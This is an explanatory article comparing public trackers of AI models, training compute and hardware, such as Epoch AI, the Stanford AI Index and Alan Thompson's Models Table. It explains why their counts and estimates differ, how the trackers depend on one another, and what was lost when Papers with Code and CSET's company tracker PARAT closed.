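# Rival public trackers of AI models, compute and hardware, and why their figures differ

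## What do the trackers measure, and who runs them?

An AI tracker is a public, regularly updated dataset or report that records AI models, the computing power used to train them, or the chips and data centres they run on. A research nonprofit, several university centres, an intergovernmental body, a Chinese state institute and a private individual run the best-known ones. Governments and journalists rely on the trackers' figures partly because developers publish so little. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Much of what outsiders know about those systems is therefore estimated.

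The trackers often seem to contradict one another, sometimes because they count different things. Xinhua's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025) reported that China had released 1,509 large AI models by July 2025, while Stanford HAI counts 30 notable Chinese models for the whole of 2025. Both figures can be right, because Xinhua's is a running total of everything its source classed as a large model, while Stanford's covers a single year and only models that passed a test of importance. Gaps are harder to explain when two trackers count the same thing but estimate it differently.

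### The basic measures

A model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Most of them are the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, so a layer that joins 1,000 neurons to another 4,000 has about 4 million parameters. *Estimation*, a documentation page from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same kind of calculation to get 210 million parameters for the 2017 transformer, the design from which today's language models descend. Its developers reported 213 million. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion.

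A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one piece of text. It splits some of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through a few of them. The parameters it uses are called *active parameters*. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B includes both counts, 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, or about 4 percent. Two trackers can therefore list sizes for this model that differ more than twentyfold, and both can be correct, if one counts total parameters and the other counts active ones.

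Developers measure training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A program might split "trackers" into two tokens, "track" and "ers". The 2017 transformer trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens counting repeats. If a developer runs a dataset of 1 trillion tokens through a model four times, one tracker may record 1 trillion (the size of the dataset) and another 4 trillion (the amount of training).

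A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 and then adding 0.5 takes two FLOP. Some chips do both steps at once, but Epoch still counts them as two because chipmakers quote their speeds that way. A source that counts them as one will report half as much for the same work. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, so a full day at top speed would give about 10¹⁹ FLOP (a 1 followed by 19 zeros).

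*Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. For ordinary language models, it is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes two operations per parameter to run forward through the network, and about four more to run backward and work out how to adjust each parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the active parameters. Llama 2-70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch also estimated the figure from the hours that Meta's chips ran, assuming a *utilization* (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves) of 40 percent, and got 7.7 × 10²³. The two estimates are close, but Meta disclosed a great deal about this model.

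Because chips differ widely in speed, hardware trackers convert chip counts into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. For example, 10,000 chips with half an H100's computing power count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the largest data centre it knows of, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures computing capacity, whereas training compute is the total computation used to train a model. Converting between the two requires knowing how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity was used.

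### Trackers that record individual models

Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that began in 2021, keeps the largest of the model databases described here. Its staff first assembled the data for a report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and still add to it. Each record covers one trained model, and the records go back to 1950. The entry rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* exclude designs that were never trained, however influential. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that took the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right.

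Epoch AI's database covers many models, but many of its fields are empty. *Records*, Epoch's guide to the columns, gives a total of 3,731 models, of which 1,128 count as notable because they meet at least one test such as heavy citation, high cost or wide use. The database has a training compute figure for 1,429 models (38 percent), a parameter count for 2,377 and the number of chips for 860. Utilization, which is needed to estimate compute from hardware, is available in its preferred form for just 63. A chart of training compute from this source therefore leaves out most of the database. The missing models are not a random sample, since a figure exists only where somebody disclosed enough information to produce one.

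Epoch adds new models through a weekly automated search and by hand. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, it aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but obscure ones can lag by months. The downloadable file changes daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). The database held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026, and has since grown by almost 200, so any figure from it needs the date of its *snapshot*, the copy of the database used. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, thinner for specialised fields such as audio generation, and sparse before 2010. Epoch has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly from textbooks and reviews.

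Epoch also keeps hardware datasets on the specifications of more than 170 AI chips, the volume of chip sales, the companies that own the chips, over 500 large computing clusters, and data centres that its staff follow through satellite images and building permits.

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from philanthropy. Its *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of it in one award in October 2026. Some $2.7 million went specifically to the data centre tracker. Epoch also works for companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a wider portfolio. It discloses all of this and says that before taking on a partner it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. The notes column, where Epoch gives its evidence for particular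 entries, is probably a better safeguard for outsiders. It has notes for 45 percent of models, and anyone can redo the calculations there, as with Llama 2.

Stanford HAI publishes the Stanford AI Index once a year. The index first appeared in 2017 and covers much more than Epoch's database, with chapters on everything from research papers to education. But it relies on Epoch's list of notable models for its model counts. The 2026 edition uses a snapshot of that list from February 12, 2026, which contains 95 models for 2025. Stanford HAI warns that this hand-picked set is not a census. Epoch keeps adding older models as well as new ones, so totals for past years can change between editions.

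The AI Index also uses Epoch's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity, 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is based on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Its count of data centres comes from another firm, Cloudscene, and counts each facility once, whatever its size. A campus like New Carlisle therefore counts the same as a modest server hall, and Stanford HAI cautions readers about this. The Index also becomes dated between editions. By December, the models in the 2026 edition are at least ten months old.

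One person, Alan Thompson, runs the *Models Table* on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Charts on the page go back to April 2022, and the table now has more than 800 large language models, one per row. Thompson adds models as developers announce them and tends to list variants separately. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has one entry for the version that reasons at length and another for the version that simply follows instructions. For each model, he records the total number of parameters (never only the active ones), the number of tokens it was trained on (including repeats and fine-tuning), and its scores on several well-known tests.

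Thompson's table has no column for FLOP. It instead gives each model an ALScore, which he calls a "quick and dirty" rating of the model's power. The score is the square root of parameters times tokens, both in billions, divided by 300. For Llama 2-70B that is √(70 × 2,000) ÷ 300, or about 1.25, just over the score of 1 that marked a powerful model in mid-2023. For dense models the score rises and falls with training compute, since both depend on parameters times tokens. This relationship doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, because the score counts all their parameters and the calculation of compute counts only the active ones. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores nearly five times as high on its total parameters as it would on its active ones.

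Thompson also fills in sizes that developers haven't published. He lists 5,000 billion parameters for each of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and 3,000 billion for each of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. These repeated round numbers look like guesses. They may be good ones, but they appear in the same column as figures that developers have confirmed. Epoch gives no parameter count for more than a third of its models. Thompson's table is the better choice for complete coverage, but Epoch's is usually better for finding out where a number came from.

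Stanford also runs Ecosystem Graphs, a tracker separate from the AI Index. It comes from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A *foundation model* is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. The project records datasets and applications as well as models, and links each to the things it depends on. The launch announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), includes the question of which products would suffer if OpenAI's service for outside developers went down. Epoch's database lists its entries in separate rows and wasn't designed to answer that question.

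*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) counted 568 of these "assets", 359 of them models, up from 262 assets in the first version of the paper (2023). At the time of the later paper, the team updated the collection weekly and acknowledged that its choices were subjective. The sharing site Hugging Face alone had more than 150,000 models, so the team picked those that were socially prominent, had an outsized effect or represented a wider class, making sure, for example, to include at least one music model. South Korean officials contacted the team to help add Korean models that the English-language press had missed. All sizes of a model family share one entry, so Llama 3 counts once. Entries can include training details such as emissions and hardware, mostly as the developers reported them, but the team does not set out to estimate training compute.

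Papers with Code recorded the test results of AI models. The site dates from 2018, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, and Meta ran it until closing it in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) describes each result as a combination of task, dataset and metric, such as recognising objects in the ImageNet collection of photographs, measured by percentage correct. For each combination, a leaderboard showed the best model so far, with links to the paper and the code. (Codesota wants to be the site's successor, so its view of what users lost is not neutral.) Because a versatile model could appear on dozens of leaderboards and an unpublished one on none, the site was better for finding out which models had set records than for counting models. It did not estimate compute. The surviving copies are static, as Coursera's *Papers with Code* notes, and contain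 nothing newer than July 2025.

### Trackers that count by country

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) produces many official Chinese counts. It dates from 1957 and describes itself, in a profile on the website of the industry association GSA, as a research institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also works on policy. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, mentions CAICT's advice to industry on standards and technical trials.

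The best-known number attributed to CAICT is the one at the start of this section, 1,509 Chinese large models, or 40 percent of the world total. Its origin is not entirely clear. Yicai Global (2025) credits CAICT with the count. Xinhua attributes it only to information presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the global total was given as 3,755, and names CAICT as the source for a different figure, the number of AI companies. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) also cites the conference, by way of Xinhua. CAICT is probably the source, but the many articles that repeat the number don't independently confirm it.

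A total like this counts released models but doesn't measure how large they are or how much compute they took. It also isn't updated on a regular schedule. The figures CAICT issued in August 2026, reported in China Daily's *China's AI industry tops 1.2t yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026), covered companies and the size of the industry but included no new count of models. The number of Chinese AI companies rose from over 5,100 in July 2025 to more than 6,600 in June 2026. Some of that rise may reflect a change in definition, since CAICT has meanwhile led the drafting of two standards on what the AI sector is and which firms belong to it.

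OECD.AI compares countries by their AI hardware. It is a policy observatory launched in 2020 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body funded by its member states. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Compute aims to help governments find out how much computing capacity lies within their borders. Its *AI Compute* data counts *cloud regions*, locations where a cloud provider runs data centres, rather than models or chips. The OECD finds these regions in public sources, checks which can run AI workloads and sorts economies by what is available. Because it covers only the major providers' public clouds, it leaves out any cluster that a company builds for its own use and does not rent out, however large.

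Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts different things from the other trackers. Its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) offers free tools and datasets. Of these, people most easily mistake the Country Activity Tracker for a rival to Epoch's. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it compares countries on research papers, patents and private investment in AI companies. CSET released the tool in August 2022, updates the underlying data at least once a quarter, and made its last major update in October 2025.

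Patents are counted by family, meaning all the filings for one invention, and each family belongs to the country where the first filing took place. An invention that a Korean firm files first in the United States and later in Seoul counts once, for the United States. The investment data come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company finance, and cover only private deals such as venture capital. They exclude investment in companies on the stock market, as well as what Google or Microsoft spends on its own AI work. In the figures on cross-border investment, a deal counts at its full value for every country with an investor in it, because the shares of individual investors are rarely public. If a French fund and a Japanese fund join the same $100 million round, each country shows $100 million. The publication data rely mainly on English-language sources and miss many Chinese papers.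 Data for recent years are also incomplete, especially for patents.

ETO's *Our datasets* includes a dataset with research, patenting and workforce indicators for hundreds of companies, though CSET has closed the online company tracker that displayed them. Another dataset covers the tools, materials, countries and firms involved in making advanced chips. It shows who supplies what, but not how many AI chips exist or who owns them.

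CSET's tools measure how active a country is in AI research, invention and start-up finance, and none of them estimates the compute of an individual model. Epoch tracks which models exist and how much computation went into them. If a listed company trained the world's largest model with its own cash, published no paper about it and filed no patent, Epoch would add a record at the top of its charts, but CSET's Country Activity Tracker would not change. In Stanford HAI's report, China leads in publications and patent grants while the United States leads in notable models, and these rankings are compatible because they measure different things.

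The table compares what the eight trackers cover.

| Tracker | Unit counted | Compute estimates? | Hardware data? | Update rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Trained model; separate datasets for chips, clusters and data centres | Yes, for 38% of models | Yes | File changes daily; weekly search for new models |
| Stanford AI Index | Notable model, from Epoch; also papers, patents and more | Yes, from Epoch | Yes, from Epoch and Cloudscene | Yearly |
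| Models Table | Large language model, often with variants separate | No; parameters, tokens and ALScore | No | As developers announce models |
| Ecosystem Graphs | Dataset, model family or application | No; some reported training details | Only as reported for particular models | Weekly in 2024 |
| Papers with Code | Test result: task, dataset and metric | No | No | None since July 2025 |
| CAICT | Released large model; AI company | No | Not in these counts | Occasional announcements |
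| OECD.AI (compute data) | Public cloud region | No | Yes, by location, without chip counts | Periodic |
| CSET Country Activity Tracker | Paper, patent family, private investment deal | No | No; separate dataset on the chip supply chain | At least quarterly |

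## Which trackers depend on one another, and what happens when one closes?

The trackers in the table share much of their data, and Stanford HAI borrows the most. Besides its model counts and chip total, the AI Index takes its figures on parameters, training text, training time and training compute from Epoch AI, according to the chart credits in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists seven organisations that supplied data. Epoch is the only one that tracks individual models.

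Epoch AI releases its data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it if they give credit. But copies can end up differing from the original. The AI Index's figures differ partly because they come from an older snapshot, and partly because the Index counts DeepMind's models under Google in its tallies by organisation. A reader who counts Google's models in Epoch's current file may therefore get a different number from essentially the same data.

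Copying can also add mistakes. The AI Index compares the water that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses in a year with people's drinking needs. The figure is 12 million people in the separately published chapter but 1.2 million in the full report's opening summary. At least one of these is wrong, and others could repeat either.

Other organisations repeat the AI Index's findings. The United Nations University (UNU) published highlights from the 2026 edition, including that "independently estimated training compute keeps climbing". The estimates are independent in that they don't rely on developers to publish a figure. But they all come from Epoch, so someone who reads Epoch, the AI Index and the UNU page sees the same estimates three times.

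### Where Epoch finds its models

Epoch also borrows, but mostly to find models to include. Owen and Rahman, who wrote the documentation for Epoch's database, thank eleven sources in which staff found one or more models. These include Alan Thompson's Models Table, Papers with Code, Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs and Hugging Face. Less well-known sources include the Akronomikon, from the French company LightOn AI; a directory of language models kept by the researcher Stella Biderman; a leaderboard of Chinese language models from OpenCompass; and a 2022 database from the forecasting site Metaculus. The list doesn't show how many models Epoch found through each source, which could be one or several hundred.

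Epoch uses these sources to learn that a model exists. Its staff then look for the developer's paper or announcement and fill in the record themselves. If Thompson guesses a model's size wrongly, Epoch won't necessarily repeat the mistake, even if it first heard of the model from his table.

Trackers sometimes borrow from one another in a circle. Stanford HAI publishes the AI Index and also includes the centre behind Ecosystem Graphs. Epoch's staff could find a model in Ecosystem Graphs and add it to their database. Stanford HAI would then count the model in the Index and credit Epoch, which would look like outside confirmation even though Stanford's own researchers had found the model.

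Thompson borrows very little from Epoch, but he uses one of its estimates to support his own. Thompson (2026) notes that Ege Erdil of Epoch also estimated that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, has about 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that his figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Thompson adopted that margin as the outer limit for his own estimates, so when he lists 2 trillion parameters he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and perhaps as many as 4 trillion.

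| Who borrows | From whom | What they take | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Epoch AI | The list of notable models and the estimates for them | It appears in both |
| Epoch AI | Models Table, Ecosystem Graphs, Papers with Code and others | Mainly the names of models | A wrong estimate can stay behind, but a model that everyone overlooked stays missing |
| Models Table | Epoch AI | An estimate for comparison, and a margin of error | Both figures may rest on the same wrong assumption |

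### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose two researchers estimate the size of a model, and each is typically off by a factor of two. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the geometric mean of the two estimates is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. If the second researcher copied the first, the mean is still typically off by a factor of two, even though readers see two sources that agree.

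Most real cases lie somewhere in between, because researchers who never copy one another may still start from the same evidence. In November 2025 the chief executive of xAI disclosed that the company's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. Any number of trackers can now list 3 trillion, and they will all be repeating one statement. Where a developer has disclosed nothing, Thompson works from prices, test scores, chip supplies and news reports, and most of that is open to any other estimator. (He also has private contacts at several labs, which outsiders can't check.)

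Thompson and Erdil's matching estimates for o1 don't settle its size, particularly if both reasoned from similar evidence. Thompson also reproduces results from Bojie Li of Pine AI, who estimates the size of closed models by testing how many facts they know. Li's method, calibrated on 89 models with public weights, gives about 3.5 trillion parameters for o1, more than seventeen times the figure that Thompson and Erdil share. Even the bottom of Li's range, 1.2 trillion, is six times their figure. Thompson replies that the method measures how much knowledge a model holds, which need not match its raw size. He may be right, and Li's estimate may be the wrong one. Whether matching estimates are independent also matters for the rest of Thompson's table, because he gives a figure a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree on it.

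Borrowing a list of names causes a different problem, which mostly affects counts. Two separately compiled lists can be used to estimate how many models both have missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one tracker lists 100 models, another lists 80, and 40 appear on both. The second tracker includes 40 percent of the first one's models, so its 80 models are probably about 40 percent of all models, which puts the total at about 200. Together the trackers list 140, so about 60 are missing from both.

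If the second tracker then copies the 60 models it lacked from the first, its list grows to 140 and includes every model on the first list. The same calculation now gives a total of exactly 140, which leaves out the 60 models that neither tracker has found. Epoch searches other trackers, which makes its database more complete and helps most users. But it also means that a large overlap between Epoch's list and Thompson's is poor evidence that the two have found nearly everything.

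When one tracker copies another's estimate, the warning that it is an estimate can get lost. Thompson prints his own estimates in italics and disclosed figures in ordinary type. Copying the numbers into a plain data file removes the italics, so readers of that file can't tell his estimates from the disclosed figures.

### The end of Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in July 2018, and Meta, then called Facebook, bought it in December 2019. According to Codesota, the purchase came with a public promise that the site would remain "neutral, open and free". Meta closed the site without notice on July 24 or 25, 2025. Users first saw error messages and garbled text. The address then led for a while to the project's GitHub page, and later to Trending Papers, a new feature on Hugging Face.

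Hugging Face's Trending Papers serves a different purpose. It ranks papers by how many people have recently starred their code on GitHub, which measures attention, so a highly ranked paper may hold no records.

People connected with the site confirm the outline of this story. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels Rogge (2026) of Hugging Face's open-source team describes his own version as a revival of a website "we all loved". He has blamed the old site's decline on neglect after the sale to Meta. A person who says he handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team has written that the company let the site rot.

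Much of the data survives. Papers with Code had already published the site's full dataset on GitHub. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which lists Rogge and Christopher Akiki as members, divides the material into five datasets: about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 entries for datasets, 8,730 for methods and 2,250 for tables of results.

Published figures for the site's size differ widely. Coursera, citing a blog post by Stojnic, gives more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Codesota gives 79,817 papers, 9,327 benchmarks and 5,628 datasets at the site's peak. The archive has over seven times as many papers as Codesota gives and nearly three times as many datasets, but fewer than a quarter as many results tables as Codesota gives benchmarks. Stojnic's figures probably come from the site's early years. Codesota's may come from an old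 copy, and it describes the 79,817 as papers in one place and as links between papers and code in another. The archive may have fewer results tables because a row for one task can hold the leaderboards for several datasets.

When Meta closed Papers with Code, it stopped updating the results. Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* records that the live leaderboards went offline, along with the old programming interface that let other software look up results. A copy from July 2025 is still good evidence of who held a record in 2022, but it can't show who holds one today. A tracker like Epoch, which counts record-setting performance as one reason to call a model notable, must therefore check more individual tests and papers by hand.

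Codesota started with the old site's data. Its *How it works* page describes inheriting all 79,817 papers and 9,327 benchmarks, but lists only 1,519 indexed results, on 146 datasets. Codesota promises to rerun tests and correct results that papers got wrong. Until it does so for a particular result, that entry is only as reliable as the old site's.

### The revived site

Rogge's version opened in May 2026 at the same address as the old site, but ending in .co instead of .com. He uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards from the results, which he checked himself at the launch. The old site worked more like a wiki. Agents can read papers much faster than volunteers can, but they can also misread tables of results in the same way hundreds of times, and one person can check only a limited number of results.

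Rogge started the leaderboards with prominent papers that he already knew had set records, such as those for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. A week after the launch, the site had about 3,000 test results, and he was gradually adding more, beginning with models that run in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for models with downloadable weights. Closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic were therefore less likely than open models to appear in the site's early coverage, however well they performed.

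In other ways the new site covers more. It accepts work published only as a blog post or a GitHub page, which matters now that developers often announce a model without a formal paper. DeepSeek's V4 was added this way. A leaderboard can show several measures at once, such as word error rate and speed for speech recognition. The site also links papers to their predecessors and successors.

It has grown since then. Plushcap's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, a summary of a later post by Rogge, reports that the search index holds more than 110,000 papers and gets small updates every hour. That is about a fifth of the number of papers in the old archive. The index can include papers without test results, so the figure is a better guide to how well the site works as a library than to its leaderboards.

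Rogge has made the site easier to rescue than its predecessor was by regularly copying its database to *paperswithcode-backups*, a folder under his own Hugging Face account. The folder held 60 files by June 2026. But the account belongs to one employee of a company that is being sold. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay an open platform and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion*. Meta's earlier promise, which lasted five and a half years, was specifically about Papers with Code, while Huang's covers the platform as a whole and doesn't mention the site.

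### A more orderly closure

CSET shut its company tracker, PARAT, on May 11, 2026, and archived the dataset behind it the same day. PARAT covered all of the S&P 500, among other companies. Anyone can still download the final version of the dataset, but ETO, the CSET project that built PARAT, says in the documentation that there will be no more updates. The company pages are no longer available, though the files still contain a column of links to them.

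Some of PARAT's data was out of date well before the closure. ETO last updated the dataset as a whole in October 2025, but the workforce figures date from late 2024, when ETO paused updates to them to change the underlying data feeds and never resumed. A user who opened PARAT in April 2026 would have seen a working website with workforce data more than a year old.

Some of the archived figures will stay useful longer than others. Patent offices publish slowly, so PARAT's figures for recent patent growth already described a period three to six years in the past. Another year of age matters less for them than for a count of a company's AI workers. The ten-year totals of research papers are still useful for comparing large, established companies. The archive is a poor guide on almost every measure to a firm that began to grow quickly in 2025.

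### Small teams and paid data

Stanford was still updating Ecosystem Graphs in 2024, but it isn't clear whether it does now. The original paper, *Ecosystem Graphs*, expressed the hope that the wider community would maintain the collection. An abandoned tracker that stays online is in some ways worse than a closed one, because nothing warns readers that it is out of date. Readers should therefore check the date of the newest entries before using Ecosystem Graphs as a list of current models.

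The Models Table depends on one man, Thompson, who documents each model by hand. The collection now has more than 30,000 data points, but only about 10,000 are in the free table. The rest are in Models Table Pro, which he sells to institutions through his company. *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)* (Life Architect Consulting, 2026) describes it as an extension of the public table.

Unlike the free table, the paid one gives training compute in FLOP, active parameters, training hardware, and estimates of cost, energy use and carbon emissions. Customers can change assumptions such as chip efficiency and hourly prices, which suggests that Thompson calculates many of these columns by formula from a model's size and amount of training text. Somebody with the free table could get a rough compute figure for an ordinary model using the formula in the previous section. For a mixture-of-experts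 model, they would first have to find the active parameters elsewhere.

The confidence grades are harder to replace. Thompson grades his figures for total parameters, active parameters and tokens, but only paying customers see the grades. The free table marks estimates in italics but doesn't show how confident he is in each one.

The licence also makes the paid data hard to preserve. Customers may publish charts and analysis based on the private columns, but they may not pass on the columns themselves, and they must stop using the data when the licence ends after 12 months. If Thompson retired, the charts his customers had published could stay in circulation, but no customer could lawfully put the full table online and keep it updated.

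If Epoch closed, its licence would allow another group to take its files, with the notes that explain many of the estimates, and continue from there. That group would still need to find staff and funding. Until somebody took over, the next AI Index would have no new list of notable models to count, and Stanford HAI would have to build its own or reprint the old one.

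## What counts as a model?

Two of the world totals are close only by coincidence. Xinhua's report from the World AI Conference put the number of large models launched worldwide by July 2025 at 3,755, and Epoch AI listed 3,731 models in November 2026. Epoch's list starts in 1950 and includes early learning machines, game-playing programs and image classifiers that are not large models. It also covers sixteen more months of releases.

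Other totals differ widely from these. Thompson's *Models Table* lists more than 800 language models. The AI Index once used Ecosystem Graphs to count 149 foundation models released in 2023. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports "over 3M models" on the company's site. Most of the difference comes from which models each tracker includes and whether it counts model families, individual versions or uploaded copies.

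| Source of the count | Total | Date | What gets one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Over 3 million | 2026 | A public folder of model files |
| CAICT (probable source) | 3,755 | July 2025 | A "large model", with no definition given |
| Epoch AI, all models | 3,731 | November 2026 | A documented model that somebody trained |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 1,128 | November 2026 | A model that also passes a test of importance |
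| Models Table | Over 800 | 2026 | A language model, often one version of it |
| Ecosystem Graphs | 359 | 2024 | A family of foundation models |

### Epoch's tests

Epoch AI's entry rules are loose. A model must be reliably documented as existing, have a component that learns, and have actually been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed.

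There is no minimum size, and many of the models on Hugging Face could probably qualify. The total of 3,731 therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly Epoch's staff have searched. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation from 2024, mentions a drive to add 1,000 systems and a bounty for people who identified missing ones. The full list also includes models that staff found while researching other subjects, such as AI for biology. A jump in the number of biology models could mean that researchers developed more of them or that Epoch spent more time studying the field.

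The label "notable" is harder to get. A model must pass at least one of six very different tests.

The citation test requires more than 5,000 citations. Few papers reach that number in their first year, so mostly older work passes, and a model can become notable long after its release. The test is also of little use for a model that a company announces in a blog post, with no paper to cite.

To qualify on cost, a model must have cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model trained so far, whichever is greater. The 1 percent threshold is the greater one once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. If that model cost $500 million, for example, others would need to cost at least $5 million. A $2 million model could therefore qualify in one year and a similar one fail a few years later. Epoch has a cost figure for only 225 models,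 so staff presumably often have to judge from the amount of compute or from what they know of the developer.

To pass the usage test, a model must have more than a million monthly active users. Applying this test also takes some judgement, because companies usually publish user numbers for products, not models, and one product can run on several models.

A model can also qualify if it was the best in the world at something when it was released. Epoch normally wants a result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. But Epoch makes exceptions, as it did for GraphCast, a weather model with no standalone benchmark. GraphCast's developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database,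 and Epoch accepted that as convincing.

Epoch's historical significance criterion covers models that weren't the best at anything. Many early neural networks did worse than rival techniques but influenced later work. Epoch looks for evidence of such influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models.

Finally, staff can mark a model as notable at their discretion if they think it matters as much as the others. Their example is a model that does an important task unusually well for its cost without setting a record. This rule is sensible because any fixed list of tests will miss something. But the column that records why each model is notable has five possible values, and discretion isn't one of them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,128 models were included this way.

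The preference for the largest version of a model family lowers the count further. According to the 2024 guide, including all five sizes of a single design would give that design five times the weight in any statistics. At the time, Epoch used a field called "Exclude" to keep the smaller sizes out of its view of notable models. No general rule excludes fine-tuned models, which start from an existing model and get some extra training. The database lists a base model for 709 of its entries, or 19 percent.

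Epoch's coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026 its database had 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward. Research did shift toward language, but Epoch describes its coverage of the earlier period as less thorough, so these counts are only a rough guide to the size of the shift. In the specialised fields that Epoch covers thinly, a low count is weak evidence of how many models exist.

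### How Epoch's definitions have changed

Some of these rules differ between pages of Epoch AI's site. The 2024 guide has four tests of notability, with a citation threshold of 1,000 and no cost test. The main data page still gives 1,000 citations, but the detailed rules give 5,000. The main data page also defines notability twice, once with the cost test and once without it.

The 5,000 limit is almost certainly the current one. The detailed rules use it again in a worked example, where a game-playing system qualifies partly because its paper has over 5,000 citations. The main page refers readers to those rules for more information, and its own wording closely matches the 2024 guide, so it looks like text that nobody has updated.

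Frontier models are those with the most training compute at the time of their release, but the definitions differ on how many qualify. The main data page and the documentation overview define them as the top 10, while the guide to the columns defines them as the top 5. The top 5 is probably right, since the overview looks older because it describes a database of "over two thousand" models. The guide has the newest totals, but software may well insert those automatically, so they don't prove that its text is new. Readers can check which definition is used by downloading the file, ranking the models by compute at each release date, and seeing whether those in sixth place are marked as frontier.

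The answer should be in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, but as of May 2026 it had only three entries. The May 2, 2025 entry records that the criterion for frontier models "was clarified" but includes neither the old version nor the new one. No entry mentions the citation limit.

These changes affect which models count. A model whose paper has 3,000 citations, and which meets no other criterion, is notable under the old threshold but not under the new one. A model that ranked seventh by compute on its release counts as frontier under a top-10 rule but not under a top-5 rule. Epoch currently marks 138 models as frontier, and a writer who takes that number from the file and the definition from the main page will probably misstate what it counts. A narrower group of models can also have a different growth rate.

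The changelog records a change to the confidence labels. In the 2024 guide, "Confident" meant that the developers or other sources had reported every input to an estimate. Since June 2024, the labels have described how far off the estimate could be, at 90 percent confidence. The same label can therefore mean different things in old and new charts.

One of Epoch's worked examples is *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper about how the performance of small game-playing models improves with size. Its models exist, learn and were trained, so they pass all three entry tests, but Epoch says "No" to including them because they aren't notable. The entry for July 22, 2025 probably explains why, because until then the documentation covered only notable models, and since then it has covered all models.

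Epoch also used to have a checkbox for foundation models, which it added in February 2024 using data from Ecosystem Graphs. The current column guide doesn't list it, so users who want to compare Epoch's count with Stanford's count of foundation models now have to match model names themselves.

### Thompson's wider net

Thompson does not say how important a model must be to appear in the Models Table. His data dictionary defines the columns but gives no criteria for inclusion. Judging by the table's contents, he seems to add whatever interests him, which is reasonable for a list run by one person but makes the total hard to interpret.

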